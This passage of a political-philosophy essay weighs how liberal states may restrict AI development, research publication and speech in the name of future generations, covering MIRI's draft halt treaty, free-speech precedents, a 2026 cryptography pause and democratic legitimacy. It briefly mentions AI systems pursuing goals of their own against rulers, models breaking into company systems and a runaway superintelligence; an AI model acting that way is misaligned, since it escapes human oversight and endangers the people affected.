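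It is also unclear how probable a harm must be to count as a risk. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a test detects 90 per cent of dangerous models but also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of safe ones. A model that fails the test then has only about a 1.8 per cent chance of being dangerous. A judge who required danger to be more likely than not before suspending a model would release it. A judge who thought a 1.8 per cent chance of mass death was an obvious risk would suspend it. If that judge treated every failed model the same way, he or she would suspend about 55 safe models for every dangerous one.

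### Whether higher stakes should lower the proof required

If we weigh only costs and benefits, concern for future people can justify restricting AI. Suppose that suspending a model for 90 days costs $5 billion and would certainly prevent the harm, and that each life is worth $10 million. The suspension then costs as much as 500 lives are worth, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the harm multiplied by the number of lives at stake is greater than 500.

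| Deaths or lives lost if the harm occurs | Probability needed to justify the suspension |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 2 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone alive) | 1 in 16 million |
| 10¹⁴ (the cautious estimate of future people) | 1 in 200 billion |

It makes sense to act on a smaller probability when a million lives are at stake than when a thousand are. But nobody can show that the risk from a powerful model is below one in 200 billion. With that threshold, an official could suspend any model at any time, and the requirement to provide evidence would not limit them. Counting only people alive now raises the threshold to one in 16 million, but a developer could hardly prove that the risk is below that either.

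A case for coercion should separate the probability of a harm from the quality of the evidence for it. A one-in-2,000 estimate based on repeated tests is a much better reason to restrict someone than the same estimate based on a guess. In the particle accelerator case, the German court similarly distinguished purely hypothetical dangers from those that scientists seriously discuss. Scientists do seriously discuss the danger from AI, which might justify requiring safety tests or a short suspension. This is weaker support for a ban lasting decades, because the estimates used to justify such a ban can differ a hundredfold.

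Suspending a model is more like quarantining a traveller who may have an infectious disease than punishing a criminal. A state can quarantine the traveller without proving that they are ill, provided that the quarantine is short and doctors keep testing. Punishment requires stronger evidence, and courts do not convict people of murder on weaker evidence than theft just because murder is worse. Before imprisoning a developer for defying an order, the state should therefore have to prove the defiance to the usual criminal standard, however dangerous the model was.

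Longer restrictions should also require more evidence, because a government that has had longer to investigate has less excuse for relying on suspicion. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this principle by allowing a provisional order on a preliminary determination and requiring a full finding for a longer one. But if the Secretary can renew an order every 90 days on the same evidence, the government could keep a model off the market for years on a suspicion that was only enough to justify three months.

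## Restricting research, publication and speech

Many liberals demand a stronger justification for limits on what people may say than for limits on what they may build, because limits on speech also restrict what others may read. When a government suspends an AI model, it stops a company from selling a product. If it forbids a paper on how to train the model, it also stops everyone else from reading the paper, including people who could have shown that the paper was wrong or that the government had no good reason to forbid it.

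### Why speech has special protection

Under the harm principle, the state may restrict speech that harms others, but most speech harms others only if a listener decides to act on it. Mill thought a newspaper should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state could punish someone for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house, because a mob has no time to think or hear a reply.

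Mill also argued that silencing an opinion robs "posterity as well as the existing generation". If the opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. If it is false, they understand the truth less well because they never have to defend it. Longtermists have particular reason to take this seriously, since a mistake that nobody may criticise could last for centuries.

Limits on ideas are also more intrusive to enforce. Inspectors can measure how much power a data centre uses, but to learn whether someone is working on a forbidden idea, they may have to read private notes and question colleagues.

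Among limits on speech, American courts are most suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government stops people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. Examples include licensing systems for publications and court orders against particular articles. If the state prosecutes an author after publication, the public can still read the words and judge whether they deserved punishment, which a prior restraint prevents. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the US Supreme Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

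The best argument for prior restraint is that some kinds of information cannot be withdrawn once they are out, and punishing the person who released them does not delete other people's copies. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. The hazard may come from detailed data, such as the genome of a lethal virus, from a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, or from drawing attention to something already public.

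AI makes it harder to tell speech from action. A research paper explains a method, but a programmer still has to write the code and someone has to pay for the chips. Code both explains the method and carries it out. Hardly anyone can learn ideas from reading a model's weights, but anyone with the right hardware can download them, run the model and train away its safeguards. As AI systems get better at programming, turning a paper into a working program takes less human work.

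### MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has set out in detail what a long halt would require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop work towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people could develop it safely. The draft agreement would cap the number of computing operations used in a training run.

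| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only approved techniques |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Banned, with the same possible exceptions |

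The general ban begins at a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would have covered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach the monitored level and two years to reach the banned level. Anyone with more computing power than those 16 chips provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

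These limits would soon fail if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous value each year. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would then need

10²⁴ ÷ 3¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations

in ten years' time, which a single H100 could finish in about five hours. Governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather restrict the research that makes training more efficient. This is a serious answer to Andreessen's objection that a lasting ban would require control over all computers, but it replaces control over computers with control over ideas.

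Article VIII of the draft restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on training outside monitored facilities, and on designing and making better AI chips. An international technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments must monitor, and "banned" research, which they must prevent. Governments must not assist or encourage banned research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted as long as it does not advance general abilities.

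Research would be hard to sort into these categories. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give more of the kind the raters prefer, grew largely out of safety research. It also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. A strict official might have banned it, even though it is one of the main tools for controlling how models behave. The draft also allows the limits to extend to other routes to superintelligence if they look promising. Scher and colleagues mention connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, as a possible example.

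The head of the technical body could change the boundary immediately for up to 30 days. For a change to last longer, the United States and China would both have to agree, so either government could block one that let scientists in the other country publish more. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, avoids this by letting a majority of a 15-member council decide. But American scientists would still be subject to foreign governments' votes.

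### Enforcement and the protection of researchers

To check that nobody is doing banned research, officials could interview scientists who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones, and track their employment. American and Chinese auditors could work inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical researchers. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and think tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. If a new method needed little hardware, officials would have to monitor many more people than the 5,000.

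Each government would set its own penalties, in proportion to the offence. A footnote suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The draft protects whistleblowers well. Governments must prevent retaliation against people who report violations in good faith, offer them asylum, and refuse to enforce confidentiality agreements against them. The draft does much less for scientists whom officials wrongly accuse, or whose papers they wrongly class as banned. Researchers can ask the technical body to clarify or move the boundary, but they have no right to challenge the decision in an independent court. None of the fifteen articles protects free speech.

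According to MIRI's summary of the agreement, Article XIII would let the technical body test new models but have it keep the details secret by default. Its head would release them only if this seemed necessary to reduce the chance of extinction. Citizens would struggle to find out whether the danger that justified the halt still existed. Governments have good reason to hide some test results, such as instructions for making a virus, but they can publish a test's conclusion without the instructions.

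### Whom the agreement is meant to protect

The preamble describes the danger as "the deaths of all people and the end to all human endeavor". The deaths would be of people alive at the time, but the end of human endeavour is a different kind of loss, which someone could regret for the sake of later generations or because humanity is worth conserving. Scher and colleagues also want to prevent "permanent authoritarian lock-in", which would harm both living people and their descendants.

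They argue mainly that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that regulators take strict precautions against much less likely accidents that would kill millions of times fewer people. This argument does not depend on trillions of future lives. Even if future generations did not count, a 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people would mean 800 million expected deaths, which is enough to support drastic measures, at least for a while.

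The length of the halt is harder to defend in this way. Suppose the risk starts at 10 per cent and safety research lowers it by a tenth each year. If only living people count, the rule for waiting gives a halt of about three years at current death rates. On the impersonal view, with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance that something else destroys humanity's future, it gives about 22 years. Someone who accepts only the 10 per cent figure and cares only about the living therefore has reason to support the agreement for a few years but not for decades.

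Besides citing that figure, Scher and colleagues also think companies are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it. In Bostrom's model, even people alive today could favour a halt of several decades if the danger is close to certain and falls slowly. The disagreement about how long to restrict research is therefore mainly about how dangerous AI is, and only partly about the moral status of future people.

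### The hydrogen bomb article

MIRI's closest legal precedent for restricting research is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled whether this rule is constitutional.

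A 1979 case might have led the Supreme Court to settle whether the government can stop publication of dangerous technical information. *The Progressive* magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren did not think readers could use the article to build a bomb at home, but he feared it might help a medium-sized country get one sooner. He reasoned that if he wrongly allowed publication and nuclear war followed, "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot", and he granted the order.

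That September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November, after the order had delayed it by about six months.

The judge's justification did not depend on future generations, because he was worried about the lives of people then alive. But his reasoning resembles the longtermist argument because he compared a serious but limited loss, the freedom to publish, with a catastrophe that would end everything, and let the size of the catastrophe make up for its low probability. If judges reasoned like this whenever someone mentioned nuclear war, they could suppress a great deal of ordinary journalism.

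AI research would be harder to censor than bomb designs. Morland's article was about one weapon, whereas a paper on more efficient training would usually help people build better medical software as well as more dangerous models. Most papers also make little difference on their own. If 10,000 papers contributed equally to a year's progress, each would bring that progress forward by less than an hour, so no judge could find that publishing one threatened a catastrophe. But a few matter far more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of average progress. Since officials could not reliably pick out such a paper in advance, they would have to suppress thousands of harmless ones to be confident of stopping it.

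### Encryption code, weights and AI output

In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. Officials feared that strong encryption would help foreign governments and criminals hide their messages from American intelligence. Their concern was present security, so their justification did not depend on concern for later generations.

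Bernstein sued, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges sided with him. They held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants could not get a prompt decision from a court. The ruling has little formal authority, since the appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. But a US law based on Article VIII would have similar defects unless Congress defined the banned research narrowly and gave scientists a quick appeal. A treaty would not solve the problem, because it cannot override the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

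The state may be able to regulate what code does even if code is speech. In 2001, an appeals court in New York agreed that a program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program online, because the order was aimed at the program's effect on DVDs and not at any idea it expressed.

The same reasoning would make it easier to restrict model weights than research papers. The appeals judges in Bernstein's case stressed that people read source code, and they did not extend their ruling to all software. But scientists study weights to learn how models work, so a complete ban on sharing them would limit research. A rule against publishing the weights of a model that has failed a safety test is easier to defend, since it targets what the model can do and leaves people free to describe how they built it.

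Judges have been less certain about the words AI systems produce. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida considered a lawsuit by a mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot from Character.AI. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. At that early stage, the judge was not prepared to hold that the output was speech, but she let the company argue that its users had a right to receive it.

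In October 2024, another federal judge had blocked most of a California law against deceptive election videos. The man who challenged it had used AI to parody a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement. The two decisions are compatible, because a person who makes a video with AI is expressing something, whereas it is unclear who, if anyone, is expressing something when a chatbot answers a teenager. Both cases were about harm to people alive today, and a theory about future people would not have made either easier to decide.

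For catastrophic risks, a court might not need to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous because someone could follow them, whoever or whatever wrote them. The user's right to receive information is a better objection to broad rules, such as a ban on chatbots discussing chemistry, than to a narrow ban on such instructions.

### The cryptography dispute of 2026

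In late 2026, the US government faced a present-day information hazard. AI companies were finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three of them told officials they were making much faster progress than expected. They had not broken the main encryption systems but thought they might with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

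VandeHei found it unclear whether every company complied. *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (The Block, 2026) reports that sources told Reuters Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused this research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. Google's work had almost stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

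On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

| Act | Who decided | Whether it was voluntary |
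|---|---|---|
| Telling the government about the weaknesses | Anthropic and OpenAI | Apparently yes |
| Withholding the methods | Anthropic and OpenAI, in close consultation with officials | Apparently yes, though officials influenced what they disclosed and when |
| Pausing the research | The companies, at the NSA's request | Formally yes, but it is unclear what would have happened if they had refused |
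| Requiring security clearances for sensitive work, and giving the NSA a first look at major findings | The NSA is considering it | No, if it becomes a binding rule |
| Rejecting or pulling back unreleased models | The Trump administration, according to VandeHei | Apparently not |

A government request can work like an order. In 1963, the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that wrote to book distributors about titles it thought unsuitable for young people. Police officers visited afterwards, and a distributor stopped selling the books. The court treated this informal pressure as unlawful censorship, even though the commission could not ban anything. AI companies also have reason to worry about refusing such requests, because the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models months earlier. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden scrutiny of unreleased models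 to a secret regulatory regime, but considers the government's handling of the affair smart and proactive.

This kind of secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether companies are cooperating or being coerced. If officials can make companies stop research without issuing an order, a court has nothing to review and the restriction has no end date.

### Withholding a method and stopping research

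Anthropic had treated earlier discoveries differently. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. In December, people were still relying on the vulnerable systems, and the company kept its methods to itself. This distinction seems sensible, because publishing attacks that affect no system in use warns designers in time, while publishing attacks on systems people rely on could help attackers before anyone has fixed them.

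Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully but opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that we can trust a system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that a few laboratories or countries cannot keep mathematical discoveries to themselves. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers without such an interest have long said the same about testing.

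The discoveries support the point about containment, since two companies found weaknesses without working together. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each month that someone else finds a particular weakness. The chance that it stays secret is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent, for six months and 0.9³⁶, or about 2 per cent, for three years. Secrecy can therefore give people a little time to replace vulnerable systems, but it cannot protect them for long if they don't. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their vulnerable systems by the middle of 2027. They also endorsed Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries, which seems inconsistent with reports that they had paused their own research.

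Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. Restricting research has drawbacks even if it works for a while. The Block reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to base security decisions on "whisper networks". Buterin needed to know which systems were at risk, but he did not need instructions for an attack. Governments and companies can often release such a warning while keeping the method secret, although attackers can also use the warning to learn where to look.

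The people at risk are those whose bank accounts, medical records and messages the old systems protect, so no part of the case for secrecy depends on future generations. Most of the reason for secrecy disappears once the owners replace those systems. Some will remain for a time, because an eavesdropper who stored old messages could still decipher them.

Goldwasser's argument applies less well to the research that MIRI wants to ban. A cryptographer who finds a flaw helps others repair it, and a replacement for the vulnerable systems already exists. Discovering a cheaper way to train powerful models does not help anyone control them. But the doubt about whether research can be contained applies to both fields. MIRI's answer is to extend the ban to China and eventually every other country, which is more coherent than binding only American companies but far harder to achieve than a temporary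 agreement to keep one method secret.

### Argument and opinion

MIRI's agreement and the NSA's reported proposals would limit speech only when it conveys technical information. People could still say that AI is safe, that companies should build superintelligence faster or that the restrictions are a mistake. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act mainly require developers to disclose more about their models.

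MIRI's wording is somewhat ambiguous, because a government that must not "encourage" banned research might decide that it should silence people who praise that research. But the rest of the clause lists practical help such as funding, tools and supervision, which suggests a narrower meaning. In the United States, the First Amendment protects even someone who urges others to break the law, unless the speaker is trying to bring about immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. An essay calling on engineers to defy the agreement would almost certainly be legal there, but other countries give dissenters much less protection.

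Hendrycks comes closer to restricting opinion when he suggests that the government might block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. This would limit people's power at work, not what they may publish, but officials would have to find out what employees believe about ethics, and employees would learn to keep quiet about it. A rule against releasing a dangerous model without permission would address the same fear by restricting what people do.

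Expected-value reasoning alone does not rule out censoring opinions. If an essay in favour of faster AI raised the chance of extinction by one in a million, suppressing it would save 8,000 expected lives even if only living people counted, which would be worth $80 billion at $10 million a life. Rejecting longtermism is therefore not enough to protect free speech. Protecting it requires a right to speak, or a rule that officials may not act on such estimates.

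Such a rule is easy to justify, because nobody could show whether an essay had raised or lowered the risk, let alone that it had raised it by one in a million. An argument for racing ahead might provoke a persuasive reply and lead to better safety rules. Officials with the power to suppress dangerous opinions would also decide which opinions were dangerous. In 2026, the president called the warnings about AI a hoax, so a censor who answered to him might well have silenced Coxon before any accelerationist.

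The case for restricting technical detail is strongest when the information would specifically help someone cause serious harm and is not already easy to find. Instructions for making a virus more contagious fit that description, as does a working attack on encryption that banks still use. A general claim that such things are possible usually does not, and neither does criticism of the people who keep the details secret. If MIRI's agreement were ever negotiated, its supporters could add a clause protecting argument, criticism and news reporting, including citizens' campaigns to repeal the agreement, without weakening its limits on training or chips.

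## Who may decide on behalf of future people

A scientist whom officials wrongly stop from publishing a paper can criticise them, sue them or vote against the government. People born in 2200 can do none of this, even though a decision about AI today might determine whether they are free, or whether they exist at all. Some philosophers conclude that governments need institutions to represent them. But future people cannot dismiss a representative who gets their interests wrong, so the representative would have power without being accountable to them.

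### Votes for people who do not exist yet

Democratic theorists disagree about who should have a say in a decision. Barrett and Schmidt describe the two best-known answers. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence or representation. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone whom the decision binds or coerces should have it. Future people seem to qualify under both principles.

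If we took this literally and gave each of them an equal vote, living people would control almost nothing. On the cautious estimate of the future population, our share of the votes would be

8 × 10⁹ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 0.00008,

or less than one in 10,000. Whoever cast the other votes would rule us. Existing institutions are far more modest. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and recommend changes but cannot overrule them. Israel's parliament appointed a similar commissioner in 2001 and did not replace him when his term ended. Politicians can ignore or abolish such an office, so it remains accountable to living people but can do little for anyone else.

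A stronger representative, able to block laws, would have to decide what future people want, and representatives who sincerely claimed to speak for them could disagree. One who held the total view might oppose a long ban on advanced AI because it could prevent humanity from settling other star systems. Another might demand the same ban to prevent a permanent tyranny. A third, who expected most future people to be digital, might oppose any rule that kept humans in charge.

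It is also unclear how the two principles apply to future people. If a decision changes who is born, it is uncertain whom it affects, which is known as the non-identity problem. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that we do not rule future people, since they can repeal our laws. He is right about a licensing rule, but nobody could repeal a permanent tyranny. Future people therefore have the strongest claim to a say in decisions that might take away their power to change course.

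### Whether an emergency can make control legitimate

A government is legitimate if it has the right to rule. According to the common theories that Barrett and Schmidt survey, this right comes from the consent of the governed, from fair democratic procedures, or from laws that the government can justify to all reasonable citizens. Barrett and Schmidt see a stark conflict with longtermism, because most citizens have not consented to longtermist priorities, voted for them or agreed with them.

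Ross Mittiga offers one way around the conflict. He argues that a grave enough emergency, such as climate change, can make powers legitimate that would normally not be. If we extended this argument to all future people, it would remove almost every limit on the state, because the emergency would never end. Barrett and Schmidt expect most theorists to reject it because, although a state can lose its legitimacy by acting very badly, few people think it can gain legitimacy just by doing enough good. They add that a perpetual emergency should worry longtermists too, since it could lead to a lasting tyranny.

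John Halstead argues, more plausibly, that nearly all major theories of democracy allow better outcomes to override fair procedures when the stakes are very high. Even if he is right, anyone who wants to set democracy aside must still show that the outcome would be better. Barrett and Schmidt point out that authoritarian governments have poor environmental records. They know of only one systematic attempt to measure how well governments pursue long-term goals, and it found that democracies do much better. Democracies also tend to be richer, which may explain part of the difference.

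### Cremer and Kemp on the values of the experts

Governments already take advice about humanity's future from specialists in existential risk. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that these specialists do not represent the people whose future they study. They made this criticism from within the field, since they worked at research centres in Oxford and Cambridge that study such risks when they first posted the paper in 2021.

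They call the dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines total utilitarianism and strong longtermism with transhumanism, the view that exploring forms of life beyond the human would be valuable. Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90 per cent of the 760 respondents were men.

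Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be true. A defender could add that every field attracts people who care unusually strongly about its subject, and that other moral views dominate most of public life. This is a good defence of research but a weaker defence of advice to governments, because the resulting policies affect everyone else.

The specialists' values also affect what counts as a danger. Under Bostrom's classification, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Ord's definition is more neutral, since it refers only to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. But as Cremer and Kemp point out, we cannot tell what threatens our potential until we have decided what that potential is. They expect most people to agree that extinction is bad, but not to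 agree on which futures are worth protecting. They therefore want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of the future.

Giving the public more say would not necessarily lead to fewer restrictions. Cremer and Kemp note that citizens are often more cautious than experts, for instance about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. They also complain that the field has neglected bans and moratoria because it treats technological progress as unstoppable. In their view, a 1976 convention against hostile weather modification shows that countries can abandon a technology.

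They fear emergency powers. Because nuclear war could start suddenly, the United States gave the president alone the power to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died when governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. The powers may not have caused the extra deaths, since a badly prepared government might both rely more on emergency powers and handle disasters poorly.

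Cremer and Kemp propose that assemblies of ordinary citizens debate policies on catastrophic risk, and that a wider group of citizens then approve them. They rely partly on a theoretical result that diverse groups can solve problems better than groups of more able but similar people. Barrett and Schmidt caution that such results hold only if the members are competent enough, and they may not be when the questions are about the far future. But if experts are hardly better than anyone else at answering those questions, there is less reason to let experts decide.

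An assembly would make it much harder for officials to sacrifice living people on the basis of a calculation. But it would not represent future people, because all its members would be alive now. Later generations would get only as much protection as the members wanted to give them, much as in Shulman and Thornley's proposal to limit spending to what citizens are willing to pay.

### The public-reason test

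A majority can vote for a law that is unfair to the people it coerces. The American philosopher John Rawls and others therefore proposed a further test, known as public reason, under which coercive laws should rest on reasons that citizens with different moral and religious views can accept. A law to save people's souls fails this test even if most voters share the religion behind it, while a law against poisoning a river passes because people of every faith need clean water. The test covers only reasonable citizens, roughly those willing to live with others on fair terms, so someone who wants to poison the river can't block the law by rejecting the reasons for it.

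Officials cannot base policy on either the total view or a person-affecting view, because both are disputed. Suppose an official closes a laboratory because trillions of people might otherwise never exist. A researcher who thinks that merely possible people have no claim on us could not accept that reason, and many thoughtful people share the researcher's view. An official who dismissed a risk of extinction because nobody is harmed by never being born would also be relying on a disputed theory.

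Concern for existing children is easy to justify, because hardly anyone denies that it would be bad for a ten-year-old to die in a catastrophe or grow up under a tyranny. A child born in 2026 may still be alive in 2110, so this concern can support measures against dangers many decades away. Concern for grandchildren who have not been born is slightly harder to justify, because our choices partly determine which grandchildren there will be. Still, few citizens would say that we may therefore ignore their welfare.

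It is less clear whether the survival of humanity passes the test. People value it for many reasons, including religious faith, loyalty to their ancestors and love of art or science. Rawls called this kind of agreement, in which people support the same principle for different reasons, an "overlapping consensus". But not everyone agrees. David Benatar does not want humanity to continue, and he could still be willing to live with others on fair terms. If every reasonable citizen has a veto, he can block any law justified by humanity's survival. On a looser version of the test, a reason passes if it draws on values that are widely shared in political life, and survival is surely one of them. The looser version seems preferable, because hardly any law could be justified if every reasonable citizen had a veto.

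Even on that version, citizens share only the wish that humanity should continue, not the belief that its continuation is worth 100 trillion lives. A government could therefore cite humanity's survival to justify burdensome precautions against a serious risk, but not to justify coercing people in order to reduce that risk by one in a million.

Citizens must also be able to accept the factual case for a law. Rawls thought that officials should rely on common sense and on uncontroversial scientific methods and conclusions. A report of models breaking into real companies' systems meets that standard much better than a forecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction. By this standard, rules on testing and security are therefore easier to justify than a ban lasting decades, at least until the evidence for such a ban improves.

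### Goldstein and Salib on markets and democracy

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib think longtermists pay too little attention to ordinary liberal institutions. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), they defend democratically governed markets as the best system, even for a future with advanced AI and settlements in space. Like Schmidt, they call their view "long-term liberalism", but their claim is about which institutions work best.

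Goldstein and Salib compare longtermists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis. He did not foresee that markets would create new kinds of work, or that democracies would tax the rich and build welfare states. They suspect that forecasts of disaster from AI overlook similar adjustments. The comparison is useful, but democracies had decades to respond to industrialisation and may have much less time to respond to AI.

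Goldstein and Salib's argument about error correction requires only that voters notice when things are going badly and remove the people in charge, not that voters be wise. The losing side accepts the result because it may win next time, so no policy is final. Goldstein and Salib expect error correction to matter more in the far future, when the right policy will be harder to know in advance and a dictator might live for centuries.

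They also argue that democratic leaders have better incentives than dictators. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. A dictator who depends on 1,000 generals and officials can give each of them $1 million. A president who needs 50 million votes could give each supporter only $20, so would do better to spend the money on something everyone can use, such as clean water. A democracy is therefore more likely to pay for public goods, which could include protection against catastrophes.

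Goldstein and Salib are sceptical that advanced AI could lock in a society's values indefinitely. They object that a well-known argument for this possibility assumes a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power. No institution in history has had such power, and elections, courts and individual rights exist partly to prevent it. This is a strong argument for protecting those institutions, but it gives less reason to expect them to survive, because past rulers needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and AI might replace both. Goldstein and Salib answer that AI systems may have goals of their own and come into conflict with rulers, but such a conflict would not necessarily benefit anyone else.

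They accept that liberal institutions would need major changes. If every AI system had a vote, for example, anyone with enough computing power could create enough of them to form a majority. They suggest limiting AI systems' reproduction or share of the vote, and think many of these rules would have to be part of a constitution, so that ordinary majorities could not change them. Their proposal would therefore also bind future people to our decisions.

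### Viatopia and the long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", in which humanity would make itself safe from catastrophe and then take time to debate what a good future would be. MacAskill wrote that it would be worth spending many centuries on this debate before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or spreading to other stars.

MacAskill has since proposed a more general idea in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one possible version. He compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who has no idea what career to choose. He provisionally suggests that it might include material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, a wide range of possible futures,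 and public debate in which better arguments tend to win.

MacAskill offers viatopia as an alternative to both planning a perfect society and solving urgent problems one at a time. He rejects utopian plans because earlier generations' utopias usually look dreadful to their descendants. He thinks the piecemeal approach is not enough because superintelligence will raise many problems at once and people will have to set priorities. For instance, they will have to choose whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

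Goldstein and Salib worry about what governments would have to do to carry out these ideas. At 3 per cent growth a year, the world economy would be about 370 times larger after 200 years (1.03²⁰⁰ ≈ 370). If people wanted to finish a 200-year reflection before society changed radically, they would have to prevent even modest growth, and might have to ban AI development and the settlement of space. If the reflection is instead the ordinary debate of any free society, it has been under way for centuries and is not a new proposal.

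A superintelligent system could perhaps do the reflecting in an hour. A government would then have to either force people to obey the system's conclusions or let the system argue for those conclusions like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib regard only the second option as liberal, but doubt that the system would persuade many people.

Cremer and Kemp object to the long reflection for a different reason. Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and debate its values afterwards, but we can't say we are safe until we know which futures to avoid. We may agree that extinction is one of them, but steps towards safety will also involve choices between, say, privacy and security, and whoever makes those choices will settle part of the debate before it begins.

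Goldstein and Salib object to the formal definition of viatopia, under which a society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. They imagine a small group with good morals that could seize power and end democracy. The coup would have a 20 per cent chance of success, and success would produce a society worth 50 per cent of the best outcome. Preserving liberal institutions would certainly produce one worth 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of 10 per cent (0.2 × 50), but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which option MacAskill's view recommends.

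This example does not refute MacAskill, because he can aim for viatopia without preferring a small chance of it to a much better bet. A coup would also conflict with several items on his list, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that many of his concrete proposals are liberal, including safeguards against AI-enabled coups. A more worrying item on the list is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangements. Citizens who came to think them mistaken would struggle to change them, and someone would have to decide which attempts at change to prevent.

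### When the error is extinction

Voters can correct a mistake only if they survive it. Suppose a country makes ten serious mistakes about technology in a century, and each has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Its chance of surviving the century is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, however quickly voters correct the other mistakes. Goldstein and Salib's argument about error correction does not account for this risk, and neither does their claim that market activities almost never harm everyone everywhere, since a runaway superintelligence would be an exception.

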